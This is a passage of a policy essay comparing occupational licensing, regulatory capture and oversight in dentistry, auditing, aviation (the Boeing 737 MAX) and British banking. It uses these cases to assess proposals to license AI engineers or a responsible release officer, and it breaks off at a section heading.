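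The figures for doctors come from one state, and a doctor who keeps a licence may still have received a lesser penalty. Allensworth blames a lack of money as well as self-interest, and a lack of money would hamper a board of neutral officials just as much. Whatever the cause, the threat of losing a licence is much weaker for doctors who expect to keep theirs after serious misconduct.

### Dentists and teeth whitening

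The best-documented case of a board acting against competitors reached the US Supreme Court in *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. Federal Trade Commission* (2015). Dentists elected six of the board's eight members from among themselves, dental hygienists elected one, and the governor appointed one to represent consumers. State law gave public officials no way to remove an elected member.

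Dentists in the state began whitening teeth in the 1990s, and most of those who sat on the board during the dispute had earned substantial fees from whitening. By 2003 non-dentists were offering the service for less, often at mall kiosks. Dentists complained to the board, mostly about the low prices and seldom about harm to customers. The board put a dentist in charge of an investigation, and its hygienist and consumer member took no part. Its chief operations officer said the board was "going forth to do battle".

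From 2006 the board sent at least 47 letters ordering providers and manufacturers to stop, and many of the letters warned that practising dentistry without a licence was a crime. It also suggested that malls consider evicting the kiosks. The competitors left the market. The board never adopted a formal rule on whitening, which an independent state commission would have had to review.

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, charged the board with unfairly excluding competitors. It cited extensive evidence that non-dentists could whiten teeth safely. The board replied that it was a state agency and that federal competition law does not apply to the acts of a state. The Supreme Court ruled against the board by six votes to three. It held that a board controlled by people active in the occupation is exempt from that law only if the state actively supervises it. The supervisor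 must examine the substance of the board's decisions, be able to veto or change them, and not work in the same market.

The court reasoned that professionals can confuse their own interests with the public's without noticing, so a state that lets them restrict competition must check what they do. It did not accuse the board members of bad faith, and states can still give dentists seats on dental boards, even a majority.

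Justice Samuel Alito, who dissented, agreed that licensing rules have often served the professions. But he thought the board was plainly a state agency, and judges would struggle to decide which agencies were too close to the people they regulate. States had staffed medical and dental boards with practitioners since before Congress passed the first federal competition law in 1890.

### The case for self-government, and for the licence as a signal

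The professions argue in their own defence that outsiders cannot judge their work. The American Dental Association (2014), joined by the American Medical Association and other professional bodies, made this argument to the Supreme Court, using the example of a medical board deciding whether a clinician who is not a doctor can safely perform a procedure alone. The decision depends on the procedure's risks and the clinician's training, which they said practising doctors understand better than competition lawyers do. Board members who feared a lawsuit might permit something dangerous or avoid making any rule. Good candidates might also refuse to serve, since someone who wins a competition case can recover three times their losses.

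The association added that voters, legislators and state courts could already correct a board that abused its powers. It also defended the dentists' reading of the law, because North Carolina defined dentistry to include removing stains from teeth.

The argument from expertise is strong where a decision depends on clinical risk, and the Supreme Court accepted that states may want experts on their boards. It is weaker in the whitening case, where most complaints were about price. A state could also take the experts' advice on safety and leave the decision to someone who does not compete with the people it affects.

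Another defence of licensing is that it can help people whom employers might otherwise overlook. *Job Market Signaling through Occupational Licensing* (2018), by Peter Blair and Bobby Chung, argues that employers can learn something from a licence that is otherwise hard to see. Many states refuse certain licences to people with serious criminal convictions, so an employer who wrongly suspects a Black applicant of having a record can see from such a licence that he does not. Blair and Chung found that the pay gaps between white men and both Black men and women were smaller among licensed workers than among unlicensed ones. For Black men, much of the benefit came from licences that exclude people with convictions.

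In another study, Blair and Chung compared areas on either side of state borders and found that licensing reduced the number of workers in an occupation by 17 to 27 percent. The reduction was smaller for Black workers than for white workers. So a licence can help some members of a disadvantaged group while shutting out others, especially those with a conviction. Certification might give employers much the same information without banning anyone from working, if they trusted it as much.

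### What makes capture more or less likely

A licensing board is more exposed to capture when practitioners hold most of the votes, especially if their trade association also chooses the candidates. Adding a few public members will not change much if the practitioners can meet and decide without them. A supervisor with a real veto over the board's decisions is a stronger safeguard, but only if the supervisor knows enough to question the practitioners.

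More than 75 percent of American licensing boards can make their own rules, which may include designing and marking the exam, according to Reason, a libertarian magazine. Board members with that power can restrict entry by making the exam harder, without asking legislators to change the law. A legislature could have a separate body write and mark the exam, or require the board to show that each part tests something that affects safety.

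The people most likely to lobby for strict licensing rules are those already in the occupation, and exemptions spare them from having to meet those rules. If an exam is necessary for safety, it is hard to see why experienced practitioners should never have to pass it. A temporary exemption can be justified, because a state that suddenly barred half its electricians would leave many customers without one. Setting a deadline for everyone to qualify would avoid that shortage and still give established electricians a reason to oppose pointless requirements.

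Finally, capture is harder when people can qualify elsewhere. Kleiner recommends that states accept each other's licences as far as possible, partly because this makes it harder for special interests to tighten the rules in one state. If North Carolina made its dental exam needlessly difficult, dentists could qualify in Virginia and then move. But the state with the weakest exam could end up setting the standard for all the others. A single national licence would avoid that problem, but it would remove the competition between states, so its board would need closer supervision.

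## How do other industries divide licences between people, firms and products?

Midwives, plumbers and hair braiders mostly work alone or in small businesses, so a personal licence covers much of what can go wrong. Auditing, aviation, banking and nuclear power depend on large organisations, as AI development does. Governments regulate both individuals and companies in all four industries, and in aviation and nuclear power they also approve the product.

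### Auditing: more schooling or more inspection?

An auditor checks a company's accounts for investors, who have to rely on them. In the United States, only a certified public accountant (CPA) may do this for a public company. Despite its name, the CPA title works as a licence, which state boards grant to people who have enough education and experience and pass a national exam.

The auditor's firm must also register with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. This registration is close to a licence, because the board inspects firms' work and can bar them from auditing public companies.

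CPAs traditionally needed 120 semester hours of college, which usually took four years. In the 1980s Congress began asking why several companies had failed soon after auditors approved their accounts. The profession's national association, the American Institute of CPAs, responded by backing a minimum of 150 hours, or about a year more. Florida had adopted such a rule in 1983, and every American jurisdiction had one by 2016. Accountants who already had a licence did not have to go back to college.

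States introduced the rule at different times, so *Occupational Licensing and Accountant Quality* (Barrios, 2021) compares universities in states that had just adopted it with universities in states that had not, using records of people who first took the CPA exam between 1984 and 2004. The number of first-time candidates rose 21 percent in the year before the rule took effect, as students rushed to avoid it, and then fell about 15 percent below what it would otherwise have been.

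The rule put off strong candidates as well as weak ones. The number who passed all four parts of the exam in one sitting fell by 10 percent, and the number who failed all four fell by 14 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Losing the weak candidates did little to improve the quality of the profession because the exam already kept most of them out, though some might have passed on a later attempt.

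Barrios tested whether the extra year produced better accountants by collecting the online résumés of 17,592 CPAs in 11 states. He compared people of the same sex who had started work in the same year, some under the rule and some not. Those with the extra education were promoted no faster, took just as long to become partners, stayed with their employers about as long and left public accounting at similar rates.

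One explanation is that the rule did not say what the extra courses had to teach. Barrios recounts that an Oklahoma bill originally required graduate courses, and passed only after universities without graduate programmes got that requirement removed.

Promotion is an imperfect measure of an auditor's work, because an accountant may rise by winning clients. But Barrios found that his career measures were related to the quality of audits in each state, and that people with master's degrees were promoted faster, so the résumés could reveal some differences. *Occupational Licensing and Minority Participation in Professional Labor* (Sutherland and colleagues, 2023) found that the rule also reduced entry to the profession 13 percent more among minority candidates than among others, and its evidence suggests that the cost of a fifth year was part of the reason.

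PCAOB inspectors visit audit firms with more than 100 public-company clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. At each firm they select some audits, read the files and judge whether the auditors had enough evidence for their conclusions. The board then publishes a report.

DeFond and Lennox (2015), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, studied how audit firms audited internal controls after inspectors criticised their work. Internal controls are the procedures a company uses to keep errors and fraud out of its accounts, and an auditor who finds a serious weakness in them must issue an adverse opinion. The study followed the same firms over time, using audits for 2010 to 2013, and found that firms with worse inspection results later issued more adverse opinions. The predicted chance that a client would receive one was 2.0 percent after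 a relatively good inspection (at the 10th percentile of reported deficiencies) and 5.2 percent after a relatively bad one (at the 90th).

After critical inspections, auditors became more likely to issue adverse opinions on clients whose accounts contained serious misstatements, so the change does not seem to be only greater caution that led them to criticise sound companies too. The largest firms also charged higher fees, which suggests that they were doing more work and that clients paid for it.

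Every firm that audits American public companies is subject to inspection, so DeFond and Lennox could not compare inspected American firms with uninspected ones. Foreign firms allow that comparison, because some countries let PCAOB inspectors in and others kept them out. The two groups of auditors looked alike before inspections began. Afterwards, auditors in countries that gave access issued more warnings that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in internal controls than auditors in the other countries.

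These studies do not compare regulating firms with regulating individuals, so they do not show that governments should regulate only firms. The 150-hour rule raised an entry requirement for people who already had to pass an exam, while the inspections check finished work year after year. A state could also inspect the work of individual auditors, or license any firm that pays a fee. In the United States, licensed CPAs lead the audits that inspectors examine, so the inspections may work partly because those people know how to act on criticism. DeFond and Lennox also cite interviews in which auditors said that a bad inspection hurts their pay and promotion prospects. The evidence does suggest that checking real work can change behaviour, and that a year of loosely defined study may not.

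Checks work less well when people can predict them. *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort* examined audit firms' internal inspections, which are often predictable. Teams worked harder on the audits that their firm later inspected. If they received a good rating, they returned to their earlier level of effort.

### A weaker rule and a weaker inspector

States have begun to offer an alternative to the 150-hour rule. In May 2025 the American Institute of CPAs and the National Association of State Boards of Accountancy approved model legislation for a new route (NASBA, 2025). The route lets candidates qualify with a bachelor's degree, two years of experience and the exam, in effect replacing a year of study with a year of work.

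CFO Brew's *RIP 150-hour rule* reported that 38 states had changed their 150-hour rules by spring 2026, and in June *States overhaul 150-hour rule* (Hagy, 2026) found that only a few had yet to act. The 150-hour route usually remains as an alternative, according to CFO Dive's *Tracking CPA licensure paths*. Minnesota will close it after June 2030, according to the state's CPA society, MNCPA. It is too early to tell whether the new route will affect audit quality.

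The inspections have also changed, perhaps for the worse. George Kramer, a lawyer who worked at the PCAOB for 12 years, examined the latest results in *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026). The Big Four firms audit companies that make up about 80 percent of the value of the American stock market. Inspectors found serious deficiencies in 26 percent of the Big Four audits they examined in 2023, 20 percent in 2024 and 8 percent in 2025. At Ernst & Young, the rate fell from 37 to 5 percent in two years.

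Kramer calculates that if the earlier improvement had continued, the 2025 deficiency rate would have been 14 to 17 percent. He suspects the PCAOB has become more lenient. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises it, had replaced all but one of its board members, cut its budget and made it reduce its staff. He admits this is speculation, since the law keeps discussions between the board and the firms confidential. Audits may have become much better, but the falling deficiency rate is good news only if the inspectors are as strict as before.

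Other changes point towards lighter supervision. In June 2026 the PCAOB proposed to stop requiring the largest firms to hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). In August it planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). In its new five-year plan, the board promises to detect poor audits faster and concentrates enforcement on misconduct that causes demonstrable financial damage (Umesh, November 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). The SEC still had to approve the 2027 budget then.

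Congress reserved only two of the PCAOB's five seats for accountants, to keep the profession from capturing it. That rule stops accountants from outvoting the other members, but it does not protect inspectors from a government that wants them to do less.

### Aviation: a certificate at every level

Aviation regulators approve people, companies, designs and individual aircraft separately. The table lists the main certificates that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues, most of which are effectively licences.

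| Certificate | Who or what it covers | What the FAA looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | A person | Knowledge, flying skill and experience, with a separate medical certificate |
| Mechanic | A person | Training or experience, and written, oral and practical tests |
| Air carrier | An airline | Adequate manuals, training, maintenance and managers |
| Production | A manufacturer | A quality system that can build aircraft to the approved design |
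| Type | An aircraft design | Evidence from analysis and tests that the design meets safety standards |
| Airworthiness | One aircraft | A match with the approved design, and a condition safe for flight |

The type certificate is the closest to approval of an AI model. It covers the aircraft's design, where a mistake would be copied into every aircraft by even a perfect factory. The production certificate covers manufacturing errors, such as a missing part, which can kill people even if the design is safe.

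The certificates also depend on each other. A pilot needs a separate qualification for each type of large airliner, and the FAA decides what extra training pilots need when a manufacturer introduces a new version. If the FAA misunderstands the aircraft, fully licensed pilots can end up flying it without knowing something important about it.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. One crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in all. Regulators around the world then grounded the aircraft, and the FAA did not let it fly again until November 2020.

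The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. The software relied on one sensor at a time. In both crashes a sensor gave a false reading, MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly, and the pilots could not recover.

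The FAA had left much of the checking to Boeing. American law lets the agency delegate such work, and Boeing had a unit of employees authorised to approve parts of a design on the FAA's behalf. This made sense because the manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft best, and the FAA would struggle to employ enough specialists to repeat all their work. But Boeing paid the unit's employees and controlled their careers. As the MAX project went on, the FAA handed Boeing more of the approvals, including much of the work on MCAS.

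Boeing first designed MCAS for unusual manoeuvres at high speed, but later extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail much further. The US Transportation Department's inspector general found that some FAA flight-test staff knew of the change, but key certification engineers and the officials responsible for pilot training said they did not.

In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and described the result as catastrophic. Federal guidance assumed that a pilot would respond within four seconds. A House committee reported in 2020 that Boeing had not shared this result with the FAA, although some of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the agency knew about it.

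Boeing had a financial reason to play down MCAS. Airlines wanted their 737 pilots to move to the MAX without expensive simulator training, and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required that training. The FAA agreed that a short computer course was enough, and the pilots' manuals did not describe MCAS.

Other certificates did not make up for these failures. Investigators found that a repair shop in Florida had probably miscalibrated the sensor on the Indonesian aircraft, and the FAA later revoked that shop's certificate. The crew on the previous flight had experienced the same problem and landed safely, but the airline, Lion Air, let the aircraft fly again the next morning.

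The penalties over Boeing's 737 MAX fell mostly on the company rather than on individuals. In January 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA officials who set training requirements. It agreed to pay about $2.5 billion, most of it in compensation to airlines, and prosecutors suspended the criminal charge against it. They charged one of the pilots with fraud, but a jury acquitted him in 2022, and they charged nobody more senior. Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, lost his job in 2019 and later paid $1 million to settle a civil claim that he had misled investors about the aircraft's safety.

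In 2019 the FAA took away Boeing's authority to issue the final airworthiness certificate for each 737 MAX, so FAA inspectors had to issue it themselves. This and the FAA's other penalties were narrower than revoking Boeing's certificate to manufacture aircraft, which would have stopped production at one of the world's two dominant airliner makers.

Congress then tried to make delegation safer. A law passed in December 2020 requires manufacturers to disclose information about safety-critical systems, gives the FAA a say over which employees may act on its behalf, and forbids managers from interfering with their work for the agency. In 2024, an expert panel reviewed the results and found that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for retaliation against these employees, but that managers could still affect their pay and their ranking for layoffs.

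By then the MAX had also suffered a manufacturing failure. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight because workers at Boeing's factory had not replaced four bolts. Nobody died. The design was sound, but this aircraft had not been built to match it. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, blamed Boeing for inadequate training, guidance and oversight of its factory workers, and also criticised the FAA's supervision. The FAA limited production to 38 MAXs a month.

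These restrictions have gradually loosened. In 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's delegation programme until 2028. That September the agency let Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for some aircraft again, every other week, and in October it raised the monthly production limit to 42. In November 2025 a judge dismissed the criminal case at the government's request, after Boeing had agreed to pay or invest more than $1.1 billion. The judge said that the deal did not hold the company properly to account, but that he lacked the authority to block it.

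### Banking: an executive for every duty

In the MAX case, employees withheld a fact and Boeing paid the fine. Senior executives set the company's budget and deadlines, but it was hard to show that any of them was personally responsible for how it handled MCAS. British regulators faced a similar problem after the 2008 financial crisis. In 2013, a parliamentary commission on banking standards complained that top bankers had avoided blame by pleading ignorance or pointing to collective decisions.

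The Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which has covered British banks since 2016 and most other financial firms since 2019, is meant to prevent this. Regulators must approve a firm's most senior managers before they start the job. Each has a written statement of responsibilities, and a large firm must also provide a map showing how its management is organised. The firm must assign certain duties listed in the rules, such as protecting it against financial crime, to a named senior manager, so that no important duty is left without an owner.

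If the firm breaks a rule, regulators can penalise the manager in charge of that area, but only if they can show that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. Parliament originally wanted managers to prove that they had taken such steps, but it dropped that idea in 2016, after banks objected.

The next layer of staff are those whose work could seriously harm customers or the firm. The firm, rather than regulators, must certify every year that each of them is fit for the job, which is the "certification" in the regime's name. Nearly all other staff must follow basic rules of conduct, such as acting with integrity.

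The clearest example of the regime being applied to an executive comes from TSB, a British bank. In 2018 it moved its customers' records to a new computer system, which failed and locked many people out of their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022. The following year they fined Carlos Abarca, its former chief information officer, £81,620 for not making sure that the main supplier was ready. He had relied on the supplier's assurances without testing them well enough. An executive at an AI company could make a similar mistake by accepting a safety team's summary without asking what it had tested.

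Such cases have been rare, so most of the regime's benefit would have to come from executives acting more carefully because they know they could be blamed. The Prudential Regulation Authority, one of the two regulators that run the regime, surveyed firms for an evaluation in 2020, and about 95 percent said the regime had improved individual behaviour. But firms have a reason to give their regulator a positive answer, and nobody can observe how they would have behaved without the rules, so the survey is better evidence that firms took the regime seriously than that it prevented harm.

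The regime is also costly to run, and firms have complained about slow approvals and repeated paperwork. In July 2025 the Treasury proposed changes meant to halve the burden. It suggested requiring advance approval for fewer posts and removing the certification rules from the statute, so that regulators could write more flexible ones. The regulators separately proposed giving firms more time to seek approval for someone who fills a senior post unexpectedly. Under these proposals, a named person would still answer for each important part of the business.

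### Which failures does each level catch?

A nuclear power plant can have all three kinds of licence. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses the plant's operators, who must pass written and simulator tests for that particular plant. The company needs permission to build and run the plant, and must show that it can keep the plant secure and cope with an emergency. The commission can also certify a reactor design in advance, so that companies do not have to justify it from scratch for each new plant. If an operator fails a test, another can fill in, but a flaw in a certified design could affect every plant that uses it.

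Licences for individuals are most useful when one person's skill or honesty largely decides the outcome, and when others can tell who made the mistake. A pilot who can't land safely will fail a flying test. An engineering exam is much less likely to have prevented the MAX crashes, because the people involved already had plenty of expertise. The engineers acting for the FAA lacked independence. A personal duty to report the simulator result might have helped, if it had come with real protection from their managers.

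Controls on companies are better at catching failures that recur because of how an organisation trains people, sets deadlines and spends money. Disciplining the workers who left out the bolts would not have fixed the problems in Boeing's factory. But closing a large company can leave its customers with few alternatives. The auditing firm Arthur Andersen stopped auditing public companies in 2002 after it was convicted in the Enron affair, which left only four giant firms in the industry. (The Supreme Court later overturned the conviction.) If a regulator closed another, many large companies would struggle to find an auditor. Production limits and closer inspection are more credible threats, because a regulator can use them without shutting the firm.

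Senior managers' duties address a failure that can go unnoticed at both of those levels, in which everyone completes their own task but nobody checks the whole. They also give an executive a personal reason to ask awkward questions before a launch. The duties work only if somebody inside the company can answer those questions truthfully and the regulator is willing to pursue powerful people.

Product approval should catch hazards that a careful company has missed. It failed with the 737 MAX partly because Boeing changed MCAS during development and not all the officials who needed to consider the change learned of it. A regulator that approves a product therefore needs to know about every important change and have enough expertise of its own to recognise which changes are important.

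## Could the people who build AI be licensed?

In *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025), Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, argues that AI engineering should become a licensed profession like medicine, with a duty to the public that comes before the duty to an employer. She thinks AI engineers are beholden to their companies, much like the Boeing employees who approved parts of the 737 MAX for the FAA while Boeing controlled their careers.

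### From the degree to the disciplinary hearing

Sharma traces harmful AI to poor engineering. Her first example is the AI tools for COVID-19 that developers rushed to build in 2020. They produced hundreds within months, and some hospitals used them on patients. Researchers later examined 62 models for diagnosing the disease or predicting its course from chest scans, and found none fit for clinical use. Studies of such tools found basic errors in how developers had trained or tested them. A licensing exam could plausibly prevent mistakes like these, much as early licensing laws got midwives to wash their hands. It is less clear that an exam would help with a frontier model, because even the best engineers may not know which tests are good enough.

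Sharma's plan would start by making courses in safety, security and ethics compulsory in AI degrees, very few of which require them now. Congress would then require a licence to build commercial AI products and create a federal board, including both engineers and members of the public, to issue it. The board would decide which jobs need a licence and what applicants must show, such as a particular degree, an exam pass or a few years of experience.

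The board and professional associations would also write detailed standards of practice. Sharma would model them on the manual that American psychiatrists use to diagnose mental disorders. Thousands of experts worked on that manual for six years, reviewing research, trying out draft criteria and inviting public comment. AI engineers could hardly take that long. If they had started when OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, they would finish in late 2028, by which time most of the AI models they first studied would be obsolete.

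Colleagues or members of the public could report a bad engineer to the board, which could fine the engineer, require extra training or, in the worst cases, revoke the licence. Victims could also sue the engineer for malpractice, or failing to meet the profession's standards, even if they had never dealt with the company. Sharma expects employers to pay for engineers' malpractice insurance, as hospitals do for doctors, which would give managers a financial reason not to push engineers into taking risks. If the standards required engineers to record their decisions, as doctors keep notes, victims could also prove more easily what had gone wrong.

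### Refusing an order, or leaving

Sharma's most important argument is that a licence would let engineers refuse unsafe orders. A hospital can't make a doctor see twice as many patients if that would require malpractice. Similarly, if the profession banned engineers from publishing the weights of highly capable models, Meta could not force its engineers to publish them. In an earlier essay, *Setting a Higher Bar* (2023), Sharma answers critics who say that AI development starts with executives rather than engineers. She replies that hospital executives also set budgets, but can't cut them so far that doctors would have to compromise patients' care.

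The comparison works best where the profession has a clear written rule. If the rules banned the release of a model without a certain test, every licensed engineer would have to refuse, and the company could not ask someone else. But many disputes before a launch are about judgement, such as whether two more weeks of testing are worth the delay, and an equally qualified colleague may disagree with the engineer who objects. A licence also does not stop a manager from holding back the promotion of an engineer who refuses. After Congress tried to protect the Boeing employees who act for the FAA, managers could still affect their pay.

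Sharma also thinks personal licences would make the industry more competitive. If the government licensed companies or models, she argues, talented people would gather in the largest firms. An engineer with a personal licence could take it to a rival or show it to investors in a new company. That is an advantage over licensing companies, but not over the present system, in which engineers need no licence to leave. A licence also wouldn't provide the thousands of specialised chips that a new company needs to train a frontier model. It would probably be more useful to a small firm that makes products such as software for reading X-rays.

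Her case for sharing safety information is stronger. The American Medical Association condemns doctors who withhold new medical knowledge for personal gain, and Sharma wants AI engineers to tell their counterparts at other companies about serious risks and useful precautions. A company then could not hide a dangerous flaw to protect its reputation. But a government could require companies to report such flaws without licensing anyone.

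Sharma accepts that licensed engineers might protect themselves from competition and discipline, as other professions have done. To prevent this, she would give the board enough money to investigate complaints and appoint equal numbers of practising and non-practising engineers to it. A separate agency, such as the Federal Trade Commission, could enforce the standards. She also relies on the Supreme Court's ruling against North Carolina's dental board. That case concerned a state board, but hers would be federal, so Congress would have to write its own safeguards into the law.

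Sharma is less convincing when she plays down the evidence against licensing, quoting scholars who complained in 2018 that critics relied too much on horror stories. Kleiner and Soltas have since measured the losses from licensing much more systematically, although they left out harm to outsiders, which is one of her main concerns. A few companies could also capture an AI board, because they would employ many of the engineers qualified to sit on it. Dental boards don't have this problem because their dentists mostly run separate practices.

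### The software licence that few people wanted

American states already license professional engineers, such as those who approve bridge designs, and in 1998 Texas became the first to offer the licence in software engineering. Ken Kennedy and Moshe Vardi, computer scientists at Rice University in Texas, feared that the licence would stifle university courses and stop leading researchers from advising companies. In *A Rice University Perspective on Software Engineering Licensing* (2002), they reported that it had had "practically no effect" and that no student had asked them about it.

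A specialised exam followed in 2013. It attracted only 81 candidates in its first five sittings, according to the National Society of Professional Engineers' *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018). In April 2017, it had 15 first-time candidates, compared with 317 for chemical engineering and 55 for naval architecture and marine engineering. The national council that runs the exams dropped it after the April 2019 sitting.

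Software engineers had little reason to take the exam, because hardly any of them needed the licence. Nearly all states exempt engineers who work in industry, and companies write most of the software that lives depend on. Even in older branches of engineering, people tend to get a licence only if their work requires one. In 2001 about 40 percent of civil engineers had one, but only 10 percent of electrical engineers did.

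The exam's failure is therefore weak evidence of what a compulsory licence would do. David Parnas, a computer scientist who supports licensing, argues in *Software Engineering* (2021) that progress on it hardly matters until the law reserves certain work for licence holders. He expects some employers to resist, since licensed engineers must put public safety before profit.

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computer scientists, opposed the licence in 1999 as premature and ineffective. John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who chaired an ACM task force on the question, gave detailed reasons in *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?* (2002). Some of their objections applied only to the existing licence, whose first exam covered thermodynamics and fluid mechanics. A new licence for AI engineers could leave those subjects out.

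Other objections apply to AI at least as strongly. Examiners typically took three years to update a test, which is too slow for computing, and most states issued licences for life. The exams had become entirely multiple-choice because candidates went to court over subjective marking, and the task force thought this format unsuitable for testing whether someone could build a safe system. Experts had not agreed on what someone needs to know to build one. Because the industry was short of staff, the exam would have to set a low standard, which would do little for safety.

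Knight and Leveson were also much more worried than Sharma about malpractice suits. They feared that juries and insurers would define good engineering, and that engineers would have to choose between the safest method and the one that best protected them in court. For instance, an engineer might use a well-known test that impresses juries instead of a newer one that finds more faults.

Supporters answered some of these points. Dennis Frailey argued in *Licensing Software Engineers* (1999) that licensing would force the field to define its standards, and that if computing professionals refused to help, special interests might write the rules without them. Parnas would test what people can do instead of what they know, because much of what developers know soon goes out of date. Such an exam for AI developers might give candidates a badly designed safety test and ask them to find the flaw. But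 the answers would be harder to mark, and candidates who failed might again go to court.

### Should courts defer to AI engineers?

If victims can sue an engineer, a court needs a standard for judging the engineer's work. Bryan Choi, a professor of law and computer science, asks in *AI Malpractice* (2024) which standard would suit AI. In an ordinary negligence case, the jury decides whether the defendant took reasonable care, and it may conclude that a whole industry has been careless. In a malpractice case, the jury can decide only whether the defendant followed a custom of the profession, which may be one that only a minority of its members follow.

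Suppose every AI company tests its models for two weeks before release, and one model causes harm that a month of testing would have prevented. A jury applying the ordinary rule could decide that two weeks was too short. The engineers would probably win under the professional rule, because they did what everyone else did. Sharma values this rule because it protects careful engineers from unfair verdicts, but it would also protect careless ones if the whole profession were lax. A review of Choi's article in Jotwell, an online law journal, notes that AI developers may face far greater liability under the ordinary rule, though the professional rule could give the field's ethical principles legal force.

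Choi argues that courts should defer to a profession only if it meets three conditions, and medicine is the classic example of one that does. The work must depend on judgement because the science is uncertain, bad results must be unavoidable even for competent people, and society must need the service anyway.

AI engineers use judgement when they choose a learning algorithm and its settings, often by trial and error. But Choi considers much of data preparation routine, and thinks a model's errors are easier to measure than those of ordinary software, although the measurements have important limits. He is certain that some harm is unavoidable, because a model only approximates the real world. But in 2024 he did not think society depended on AI as it depends on doctors. He compared AI to early aviation, which American law treated as so dangerous that operators were liable for harm even if they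 had been careful. He recommended the same strict liability for AI for the time being.

Choi expected courts to move away from strict liability as AI became part of ordinary life, and many more people use it now than when he wrote. If experts come to agree on how to do the work, he sees no need for courts to defer to them, because a jury could then apply the ordinary test of reasonable care. Sharma wants engineers to agree on detailed standards and also to have the protection of the professional rule, but on Choi's view such agreement would remove the need for that protection. They also disagree about the licence. Sharma points out that courts have refused to treat programmers as professionals partly because they have no licence, while Choi thinks the lack of one should not settle the matter.

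### Who builds a model, and who answers for it?

A law that stops unlicensed people from building AI has to define who counts as building it. A frontier model depends on people who collect data, plan the training run, write code, keep the chips running and look for dangerous behaviour in the finished model. Sharma would leave the definition to the board so it could change with the technology. She would include people who train models, but leaves open whether people who compile data or run tests would need a licence. A broad definition would cover thousands of people with little influence over safety and might invite a constitutional challenge, while a narrow one would let companies move work to people whose jobs fall outside it.

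Sharma's exemption for research could leave a larger gap. She compares engineers in research labs and open-source communities to medical scientists, who study new treatments but do not treat patients. But researchers at a frontier developer may create a dangerous capability long before any customer uses the model. The exemption might also cover a volunteer who removes the safeguards from a published model, while an engineer who builds a shop's customer-service chatbot would need a licence.

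When many people contribute to a mistake, Sharma would hold the person who gave final approval responsible. She takes this idea from the 1981 collapse of a walkway in the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, which killed 114 people. The main engineer had verbally approved an unsafe design change, assuming that the colleague in charge of that part would catch any mistakes. The American Society of Civil Engineers' conduct committee rejected this excuse and found that the engineer whose seal approves a design is responsible for all of it. Under the same rule, whoever approved an AI product would be responsible for everything from its training data to its safety tests.

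This would give at least one person a strong reason to ask questions. Another engineer could have checked the walkway by calculating the load on it, but nobody can calculate everything a frontier model will do from its weights. An engineer's seal on a model could therefore mean only that the team had run certain tests and dealt with the results. If the board punished the engineer whenever an approved model did harm, few sensible people would take the job. If it punished only engineers who skipped the required tests, safety would depend on how good the tests were.

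### When a model writes the code

Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that its model Claude wrote over 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September. Its engineers increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing each line. In the third quarter, daily code contributed per engineer was more than 45 times its 2024 level.

Licensed professionals often answer for other people's work. A lawyer may sign a document that an assistant drafted, so an engineer could in principle answer for code that Claude wrote. The volume of code would make this difficult. Suppose an engineer used to write 100 lines a day and now has to approve 4,500. At ten seconds a line, reading them all would take twelve and a half hours. The engineer would have to rely on automated tests and other AI models to check most of the code. By signing, the engineer would mainly be expressing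 trust in the company's checking system, which a regulator could inspect directly.

AI-written code also weakens Sharma's argument about refusing orders. An engineer's refusal matters most when the company cannot do the work without engineers. If Claude can do the work, a manager can give it the task instead, unless the law requires a licensed person to approve the code. The licence would therefore need to cover approving work as well as doing it, and the exam would need to test whether candidates can find serious errors in code they did not write.

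### Licensing only the person in charge

A government could license one senior person for each model or laboratory, which would avoid the need to define an AI engineer. Engineering law works similarly when a state must approve the design of a building. Only the engineer who authorises the design needs a licence, however many people worked on it.

The council behind the engineering exams tried to extend this principle to other products. NSPE's *NCEES Takes On Industry Exemptions, Approves Computer-Based PE Exams* (2012) reports that the council changed its model law to require that a licensed engineer be in "responsible charge" of designing any product, machine or system that can affect public safety. States still had to adopt the change. Six years later, the council's director of exam services told NSPE that it was hard to attract candidates for the software exam if state boards did not regulate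 the field.

At an AI company, the person who authorises each release could be licensed. This would resemble the approval of senior managers at British banks, but with a test of technical knowledge. Because so few people would need a licence, it would do little to restrict entry or raise engineers' pay. It would also focus on the person who makes the release decision, whereas Sharma's plan covers many people who do not make that decision.

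The main danger is that the company would treat the officer as someone to blame. A licensed officer would need more power than OpenAI's internal safety group, which can only advise, so the law would have to ban the release of a model without the officer's signature. It would also have to protect an officer who refused to sign, or a chief executive could dismiss one officer after another until somebody agreed.

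### Treating a medical AI like a junior clinician

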